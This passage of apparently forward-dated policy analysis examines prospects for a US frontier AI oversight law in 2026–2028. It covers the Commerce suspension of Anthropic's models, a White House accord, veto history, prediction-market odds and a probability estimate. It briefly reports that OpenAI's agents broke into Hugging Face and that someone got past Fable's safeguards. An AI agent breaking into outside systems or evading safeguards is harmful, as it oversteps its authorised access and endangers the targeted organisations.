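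On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, his Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

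The two sides gave different reasons for the letter. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told lawmakers that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments.

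Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require licenses for sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The department usually changes its rules in public, but it can also impose a license requirement immediately by sending a company a confidential "is informed" letter. It has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The argument for applying this power to a chatbot starts with the fact that export rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. So if letting a foreigner use Fable "releases" its technology, Commerce can demand a license for every foreign user, wherever they live.

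The claim that using a model releases its technology is weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries, although the regulation it cited deals with military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

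Rozenshtein finds the legal theory plausible, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained what someone needed to build a cyberweapon. But he doubts that this could justify cutting off all foreign users. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet, apparently because it thought Commerce lacked that power.

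A company sued over the letter on June 23. Commerce withdrew it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. Tech Policy Press considers the question of authority unsettled. The administration can therefore threaten another company with the same kind of letter. That company would have to either comply at once or fight in court with its product possibly offline.

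### The accord and the SI Force

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the White House relied on agreements with AI developers. On August 4 the largest developers met officials there and accepted the review arrangement the June order had called for. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish it. Smaller AI companies, which could not read the rules their largest competitors had agreed to, objected.

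In September, Trump publicly presented himself as a sufficient safeguard, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). He dismissed calls to slow development as "negative forces", CNA reports. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his opposition to regulation as a reason consensus was elusive.

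Two weeks later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the SI Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The SI Force later set the December 31 deadline for hiring auditors.

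The administration also renamed CAISI again. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and predicts that Congress will ask how changes in the office's leadership and staff have affected its independence. That is a fair question because the office's findings can lead to a compulsory order.

Since the election the administration has sounded calm. Clayton told a House hearing that the November outages were not a cyberattack, and Vice President JD Vance said, "We don't see a crisis coming down," but added that the government had to be prepared for everything (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Trump does not appear to have said what he would do with any specific frontier bill.

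### His record on technology bills

Trump has rarely used the veto. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Threat Sends Chilling Message* counts ten vetoes in his first term and two in his second. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defense bill partly over technology policy, because it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. Congress overrode that veto, the only one of his it has overridden.

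The two vetoes of his second term are less encouraging for supporters of a frontier bill. One bill dealt with a water pipeline in Colorado and the other with land for a tribe in Florida. Both chambers had passed them without a roll-call vote, which means almost nobody objected, yet the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override either veto. Republicans who let an uncontroversial bill through may still side with the president once he rejects it, so a frontier bill that passed the House by a huge margin might not survive a veto.

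The technology laws the president has signed benefited him in some way. The first lady had campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and the GENIUS Act gave the crypto industry, including his family's business, the legal recognition it wanted. He also signed last year's must-pass defense bill even though Congress had refused his request to use it to block state AI laws. He did veto the defense bill in 2020, which is a reason not to rely too much on this example, but he had already lost that year's election and was about to leave office.

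The table compares the main bills with the March framework and the administration's actions. The second and third columns are inferences, because the president has not discussed most of these bills.

| Bill | What might appeal to Trump | What he might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's draft** | Ceiling on state law; hardly any federal rulemaking | Only a judge could suspend a model |
| **FRONTIER Act, July version** | Ceiling on state law; his own Commerce Secretary could suspend a model | A new official who writes rules; hearings and expiry dates for suspensions |
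| **FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision** | Little beyond the July version's powers | Stricter state laws survive; new rules on self-improvement |
| **SAFE AI Act** | An emergency power to stop a model | Stricter state laws survive |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | An existing department gets a clear power to shut down a model | No relief from state laws |
| **Stop Rogue AI Act** | Standards from an existing agency | Probably nothing |

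Trump might sign a bill that includes a power to halt models, since his administration halted two in June on doubtful authority. He has more reason to dislike the limits that the bills put on this power, such as the FRONTIER Act's clause making its own procedure the only way to restrict a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. A bill that gave his officials a firmer legal basis and few restraints could appeal to him, particularly if it also overrode state laws, but Democrats would be unlikely to vote for that combination.

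The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, seems the most likely of these to get the president's signature. It would direct the government's standards agency to develop ways of finding AI agents on a network, identifying who built them and cutting off their access. According to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), the security of AI agents may be the AI subject on which a divided Congress can most easily pass a law. But the act would not be a frontier AI oversight law, because its standards would not bind companies.

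The first bargaining between Trump and the new Congress will probably be over government funding, because neither side can put it off for long. Jones Walker notes that a funding bill could pay for more staff at CAISI, require reports and tests as a condition of an agency's money, or bar the Justice Department from spending on lawsuits against state AI laws. Such provisions control agencies rather than developers, but they are the part of AI policy that Democrats have the best chance of getting past a president who has promised to veto everything else.

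He could also let a frontier bill become law without signing it. That way he would avoid both endorsing it and fighting with voters who want regulation.

### How pledges take the place of a law

Timing is part of the evidence that executive action relieves pressure for a statute. The August meeting came two weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The accord came two weeks after ten House members from both parties asked for a vote on AI legislation, and a day before Senator Hawley's hearing. A Republican senator who had to explain at the end of September why there was no law could mention an agreement with six companies, though this doesn't prove that the White House meant to keep Congress from legislating.

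The same thing seems to have happened under President Biden. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. That October, Biden used a law meant for defense production to order developers to share information about their most powerful models. Congress passed no frontier law, and Trump later canceled the order. Congress had other reasons for doing nothing, so the example is not strong evidence that the pledges caused the delay. It does show that little remains of such measures once a president leaves.

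Pledges can also satisfy the companies. A large developer that has promised to hire an auditor already bears most of the cost of an audit law and can still change the terms, so it has less reason to lobby for a statute that would add penalties. Pledges do least to reduce demand for a law among people who never trusted them. When Trump signed the June order, Senator Sanders welcomed the president's admission that AI was dangerous but complained that the order was voluntary, and wrote that "Congress MUST act", according to California Insider.

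Supporters of a law already have most of the Democratic votes. They still need votes from Republican senators, who are the most likely to accept a White House agreement as sufficient. Pledges therefore probably reduce the chance of a law in 2027, even though they convince none of the critics.

### How acting alone creates demand

The June suspension did the most to show companies what they risk without a law. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for such a power, with protections against political favoritism, days before the letter arrived. The suspension gave Anthropic a strong interest in those protections, and its October draft bill would let only a judge suspend a model.

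Companies that Commerce has never targeted have a similar though weaker interest. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that developers and their customers were worried about how far the government was willing to intervene. Davis Wright Tremaine had asked whether officials might use their early access to models to win concessions from developers. Kessler's testimony makes that worry more concrete, because he defended a compulsory order by citing the same office that tests models under voluntary agreements. A company might reasonably hesitate to hand over its next model without a law specifying how the government may use the test results.

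The administration has the opposite problem, because without a general law it has only crude tools. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* argues that Commerce may have no option except private, one-off letters unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Such a letter could not have dealt well with the Hugging Face break-in, which involved models that OpenAI was testing in-house. Export law does not require developers to report accidents or test models properly.

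The dispute over AI chips is the best evidence that executive action can increase the demand for a statute. In November, Commerce closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, and it blacklisted a company suspected of smuggling. Lau and colleagues describe how Republicans and Democrats in Congress kept trying to write chip limits into the defense bill because they no longer trusted the department to enforce its own rules. Members of both parties could agree because they had seen particular decisions they thought were wrong. They have far less to examine in the August framework because it is unpublished.

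Something similar could happen with frontier models if Commerce suspended a model from OpenAI, Google or Meta. In June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models, so Anthropic's rivals lost nothing and may have gained customers. A letter to one of them would make the issue a concern for the whole industry, which has influence with Trump that Anthropic lacks. Even then, the companies would be asking him to give up a power he has found useful, and would probably have to offer preemption in return, which Democrats now resist.

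If courts ruled that using a model is not an export, the president's bargaining position with Congress would change. The administration would lose the only tool it has used to force a developer to withdraw a model, and it would need Congress to restore it. Congress could do that without a frontier bill if the Senate passed the Remote Access Security Act, which has already passed the House and contains no safety duties for developers.

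## What forecasters and markets say

On June 3, 2026, a contract on the prediction market Polymarket implied a 9 percent chance that the United States would enact an AI safety law that year, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* On June 11, CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* showed the same contract at 35 percent. Obernolte and Trahan had released their draft bill between those dates, which might justify some of the rise. But only $14 worth of the contract had traded in the previous day, so a single small order could have caused most of it.

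A Yes contract on Polymarket or Kalshi pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 28 cents as a 28 percent chance. Manifold works much the same way but uses play money. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities without betting, and the site combines them into one figure. The research institute RAND runs a similar forecasting crowd.

### What each question counts as a law

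Under Kalshi's contract terms, *AILEGISLATION*, a bet on Yes wins only if a new law forbids the creation of products that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), limits how companies train them, prevents certain uses of them, or restricts their sale across borders. The list does not include requirements for safety plans, audits or incident reports. A law made up only of those duties would be the country's first frontier AI oversight law, but people who had bet on Yes could still lose. The outcome is less clear for the FRONTIER Act because it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, though that power would not forbid anything until it was used.

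A law much narrower than frontier AI oversight could settle such a bet as Yes. Robinhood's page for the 2025 contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, explains that the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not do so because it covers publishing fake intimate images, not making them. A ban on using a language model to make such images would have been enough.

The rules in Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* are similar, except that they leave out cross-border sales and add requirements for human oversight of AI systems. Lieu's bill, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, would probably count, but a law on audits alone probably would not.

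A Metaculus question about 2026 is much closer to a frontier AI oversight law. Its criteria appear in a play-money copy on Manifold, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*. Rules requiring risk assessments, safety tests or incident reports count, as do limits on release, if they apply because of a model's general capability rather than a particular use. But an executive order also counts, so the president could settle the question without Congress.

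The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* counted only statutes with binding rules written specifically for AI, not executive orders or agency regulations. An oversight law would take that form, but a ban on a single use of AI would also have counted, even if it put no duty on frontier developers.

The Manifold question on preemption would resolve Yes if Congress passed any law that overrides some state AI rules, even one that puts no duties on developers. Invalidating a state law only because it contradicts a federal one would not count. The SAFE AI Act would therefore resolve the question No, because it sets a floor that states could exceed, while the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have resolved it Yes.

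### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

All the forecasting questions for 2025 resolved No. Yes contracts in Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* cost about 25 cents around April 2025 and 1 cent by December. The RAND crowd's final forecast was also 1 percent, and Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that Polymarket's version of the question resolved No.

The December forecasts were easy because only weeks remained. The April price is a better test of the traders' judgment, but one year's outcome can't show whether the price was accurate, because an event with a 25 percent chance fails to happen three times out of four.

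A Kalshi contract on whether AI regulation will become law in 2026 traded at 32 percent on March 15, according to *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a page by the crypto wallet company Solflare. By June 3 the price had fallen to 17 percent, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*. Part of the drop is expected because less time remains. If a law is equally likely to pass in any week, a 32 percent chance over nine and a half months shrinks to about 24 percent once seven months are left. Only the other seven points could reflect a change in traders' views.

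News about the White House moved the Metaculus and Manifold forecasts for 2026. In May, an apparently automated Manifold trader wrote that the price had risen 12.4 points on news that officials were studying mandatory vetting of new models. The account, which had earlier put the chance at 12 percent, bought Yes because an AI model had estimated 45 percent. The administration made its June order voluntary, and Metaculus listed the weakened order as a reason for a lower forecast on its question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. That forecast was 21 percent on July 26.

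Metaculus also asked whether a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The forecast was 35 percent in August 2025, according to a side question on how the forecast would change (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). By early November it had dropped to 25 percent (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting*, 2025). The shorter time left before the deadline would account for only about two points of that drop.

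The forecast odds of federal preemption fell over the same winter. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 percent on November 24, 2025, while Republicans were still trying to put a ban on state AI laws into the defense bill. A copy of the question from four months later showed 24 percent.

| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Money or people behind it | What counts as yes |
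|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RAND Forecasting Initiative, AI law** | Before January 1, 2026 | 1% at close; resolved No | Forecasting crowd | Statute with binding rules specific to AI |
| **Kalshi, AI law** | December 31, 2025 | About 25% in April 2025; 1% in December | $60,589 traded by about April | Limits on making, training, using or exporting language models |
| **Kalshi, AI law** | January 1, 2027 | 32% on March 15, 2026; 17% on June 3 | About $7,100 traded by June 3 | Same |
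| **Polymarket, AI safety bill** | December 31, 2026 | 28% in mid-May 2026; 9% on June 3; 35% on June 11 | $98,173 traded by mid-May | Limits on release, training or use, or required human oversight |
| **Metaculus, AI safety rule** | December 31, 2026 | 21% on July 26, 2026 | 820 forecasters | Statute or executive order based on general capability |
| **Manifold, copy of the same question** | December 31, 2026 | 26% in May 2026 | 34 traders, play money | Same |
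| **Manifold, preemption** | January 3, 2027 | 38% in November 2025; 24% in March 2026 | 6 traders, then 13, play money | Any law overriding some state AI rules |
| **Metaculus, mandated safety checks** | Before January 20, 2029 | 35% in August 2025; 25% in early November | Forecasting crowd | Law, regulation or executive order |

The latest of these forecasts dates from July 26, more than three months before Democrats won both chambers. The forecasts for 2026 are now of little use. By September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, already described the window for action before the midterms as essentially shut. Only the Metaculus question on mandated safety checks has a deadline late enough to cover the whole 120th Congress.

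### Thin trading

On June 11, a Yes contract in Polymarket's AI safety bill market cost 50 cents to buy and could be sold for only 20. The published 35 percent was the midpoint between those prices. A trader who was sure the true chance was 25 percent, or 45 percent, could not have expected to profit by accepting either offer, so the price could be anywhere between 20 and 50 cents without anyone correcting it.

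Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists 597 traders and 1,678 transactions in the contract's first seven months. That is about eight transactions a day, so small trades could move the price a lot. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* recorded a one-day fall of seven points in May, to 23 percent, on about $150 of trading. Kalshi's version of the contract had $31 of trading on June 3.

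Play-money markets have the same problem. The prices in Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, which had four traders, implied a 69 percent chance of a law before 2029 and a 66 percent chance before 2030. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any law in force before 2029 would also be in force before 2030. In a busy market, someone would have profited by correcting the mistake.

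Even among election markets, which attract far more money, many are thin. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a study of markets on congressional races by the advocacy group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, found that 87 percent of them held less than $10,000. The group's press release, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), adds that 1 percent of accounts controlled 68 percent of the midterm betting on Polymarket.

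Kalshi says that events it prices at 60 percent happen nearly 60 percent of the time, and that traders who profit from correct prices keep manipulation in check (Fortune, 2026). The watchdog group Campaign for Accountability examined Kalshi's odds for 645 primaries on the day before each election. *Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that underdogs in competitive races won about 30 percent more often than the prices implied.

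An exchange's prices can be accurate on average but inaccurate in particular kinds of market. More than 85 percent of Kalshi's trading is in sports, where thousands of games give traders constant practice. Congress rarely votes on an AI safety bill, so traders get few chances to learn from their mistakes. An exchange's overall record is therefore weak evidence that its AI contracts are priced accurately.

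Some of the people who know most about a bill are barred from betting on it. The Kalshi terms on Solflare's page exclude anyone with important nonpublic information, which would cover a Senate aide who knew that leaders had promised a vote. They also exclude employees of the Library of Congress, because the Library's records determine the outcome. This rules out analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library, who follow bills for a living. These rules are reasonable protection against insider trading, but they keep useful information out of the price.

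### Money tied up until the deadline

A bet on a law in 2029 ties up the trader's money until then, which can keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Suppose a trader thinks a bill has a 2 percent chance of passing in the next two years, and she can earn 4 percent a year on savings. She expects a No contract to pay 98 cents on average at the deadline, so she won't pay more than about 91 cents for it now. The Yes price could therefore stay at 9 cents, and she would have no reason to bet against the bill. A reader who treated that price as a probability would put the bill's chances at 9 percent, more than four times her estimate.

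An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on money held in contracts. But a trader still has to wait two years to learn whether she was right, while a bet on this weekend's football game would settle within days. Kalshi's terms for its AI contract also cap each member's position at $25,000, which limits what a trader can earn from careful research.

The effect is largest for unlikely events with distant deadlines, such as the passage of a frontier AI bill. A long contract can therefore trade at 5 or 10 percent even if traders think the law has almost no chance of passing.

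### How the crypto bill's price fell

Prediction markets on the CLARITY Act, the crypto market bill that failed in September, were better developed than those on any AI bill, and they show how fast a price can change. In early September, Kalshi's longest-dated contract put the chance of a crypto market law before 2028 at nearly 60 percent. After the vote failed, the price was 27 percent, Frances reported.

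The fall does not prove that the earlier price was wrong. Suppose traders had expected a 90 percent chance of a law if the Senate voted to advance the bill and a 27 percent chance if it didn't. A price of 60 percent would then mean that they gave the Senate vote slightly better than even odds of succeeding. Those odds may have been too high, given how far apart the parties still were, but they were not absurd. The price for a frontier AI bill would probably also move sharply on the day of its cloture vote, because the vote would settle most of the uncertainty.

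Just before the vote, Polymarket traders gave the bill a 53 percent chance of winning more than 50 Senate votes on final passage in 2026 and a 32 percent chance of winning more than 60, according to Frances (2026) in *CLARITY Act Odds Fall From 47% to 32% Across Senate Ladder*. A post reproduced in the article put the chance that the bill would become law that year at 20 percent. The 53 percent figure covered only the Senate vote, and the bill would have needed a further step after passing because the Senate had changed the House's text.

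Kalshi's later prices for the crypto law also look odd. Traders gave it an 11 percent chance of enactment before July 1, 2027, 25 percent before October 1 and 27 percent before January 1, 2028. That implies a 14 percent chance from July through September and only 2 percent from October through December, although Congress usually leaves town in August and often passes its biggest bills in December. The prices more likely reflect uneven trading than traders' views about when Congress will act.

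News reports can also mislead by leaving out a forecast's deadline. On October 10, Polymarket posted that the CLARITY Act had a 5 percent chance of being signed into law, without saying by when. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026) described this as the chance that the bill "ever gets signed". But Polymarket's contract on the Senate vote ran through the end of 2026, and the 5 percent probably covered the same period, which would make it consistent with Kalshi's 27 percent for a law before 2028.

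### What experts expect

The most systematic expert survey, reported in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), predates the year's events. In January and February 2025, 24 US experts in AI technology and policy judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were. The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which the experts could revise their views after seeing the group's answers.

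The participants thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk in the next five to ten years. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on developers among the least promising options, and gave the highest ratings to voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They grew more skeptical about feasibility as the rounds went on.

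RAND published the study in March 2026, but the experts answered before the break-ins, the Great American AI Act and the election. The study does not give a percentage for "unlikely". A measure can rank low because experts think it would do little good, even if Congress might pass it. The strongest evidence in the study is the experts' preference for disclosure, the part of the frontier bills that developers already accept.

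Law firms that have written about AI policy since the election expect Congress to be busy with AI but pass few laws. WilmerHale thinks AI will top the new Congress's agenda. Jones Walker thinks Congress is unlikely to enact a different AI policy without the president's signature, and Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts "real momentum" for frontier safety bills but says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. It considers laws on children's online safety and chip exports the most likely to pass.

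These firms sell advice to companies that worry about new rules, so they have a reason to exaggerate the chance of a law. Their caution is therefore stronger evidence than their excitement about hearings. It also fits the doubts that Fiefia and Butler expressed at the December 1 panel. Raymond James analyst Ed Mills is the main dissenter, but he gave no figure either.

### From a long deadline to a yearly rate

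The Metaculus forecast of 35 percent covered about 3.4 years, from August 2025 to January 2029. If the chance of a law is the same every year, that is equivalent to about 12 percent a year, which can be compared with one-year forecasts. The chance of no law over the whole period is 65 percent, so the chance of no law in a single year is 0.65 raised to the power 1/3.4, or about 88 percent.

That rate implies a chance of about 22 percent over the two years of the 120th Congress. The lower November forecast of 25 percent implies about 9 percent a year, or 16 percent over two years. These figures include regulations and executive orders. If forecasters thought an order or regulation was as likely as a statute, the chance of an act of Congress would be roughly 8 to 11 percent.

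Assuming a constant rate is a simplification. In July 2026, the 21 percent forecast for the rest of that year was equivalent to more than 40 percent a year, far above the rate implied by the longer question. Forecasters may have expected another executive order soon, or some may not have updated their answers. In either case, doubling the July annual rate to cover the next Congress's two years would give far too high a figure.

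### An estimate for the 120th Congress

The table has no forecast of whether the 120th Congress will enact a frontier AI oversight law, but the chance can be estimated by multiplying three probabilities: that the House passes a bill, that the Senate passes it if the House has, and that it becomes law if both have. The last depends on the two chambers agreeing on a single text and on the president's decision, or an override if he vetoes the bill.

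The inputs below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a reader who disagrees can substitute others.

| Case | House passes a bill | Senate passes it, given House passage | It becomes law, given both | Chance of a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | About 5% |
| **Halfway** | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.45 | About 14% |
| **High** | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | About 31% |
| **Strict bill, easy in the House** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 | About 8% |
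| **Compromise, hard in the House** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 18% |

A probability of 0.85 is plausible for the House because Democrats can pass a bill without Republican help and their leaders have promised action. The low figure allows for crowded schedules and disputes between committees, since majority parties have historically failed on about half of their announced priorities.

For the Senate, the halfway input of 0.45 is close to the recent success rate on first cloture votes, four out of nine. But those bills already had a place on the calendar, and a frontier bill would first have to win one. The bill's contents will also matter. Senator Cantwell has published principles that include enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to the National Law Review. Republicans would find audits before release harder to accept than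 annual audits.

The third input is the chance that the president accepts a bill that has passed the Senate, so it can be higher than his threat to veto everything suggests. Such a bill has won Republican votes, which it would be more likely to get if the White House had signaled that it could accept the text. The bills that reach the president will therefore be the ones he is least likely to veto.

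From the low case, raising the House input to 0.85 lifts the result from about 5 percent to 8 percent. Raising either the Senate input or the final-step input to 0.60 lifts it to 9 percent, so on these numbers the House matters least.

The president has some influence over both of those steps, so his position matters more than any one column in the table. With the House input held at 0.675, an endorsement that raised the Senate's chance to 0.70 and the chance of enactment to 0.95 would put the chance of a law at about 45 percent. A veto threat that lowered those two inputs to 0.20 and 0.10 would put it at about 1 percent. Someone who thought he had a 25 percent chance of endorsing a bill, and otherwise expected a veto threat, would put the overall chance at about 12 percent.

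The last two rows of the table compare two options for the sponsors. If Democrats write a strict bill that their own members like, it could pass the House easily and still be less than half as likely to become law as a compromise that narrowly passes the House. This depends on the compromise doing much better both in the Senate and with the president. If it doubled the odds at only one of those steps, its overall chance would be 9 percent, barely ahead of the strict bill.

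In the halfway case, more of the 14 percent should go to 2028 than to 2027, because close to half of a Congress's laws usually come in its last six or seven months. If a frontier bill followed that pattern, about seven of the 14 percentage points would fall between late June 2028 and January 3, 2029. A contract that ended on January 1, 2028, as Kalshi's longest crypto contract does, would not cover any of that period.
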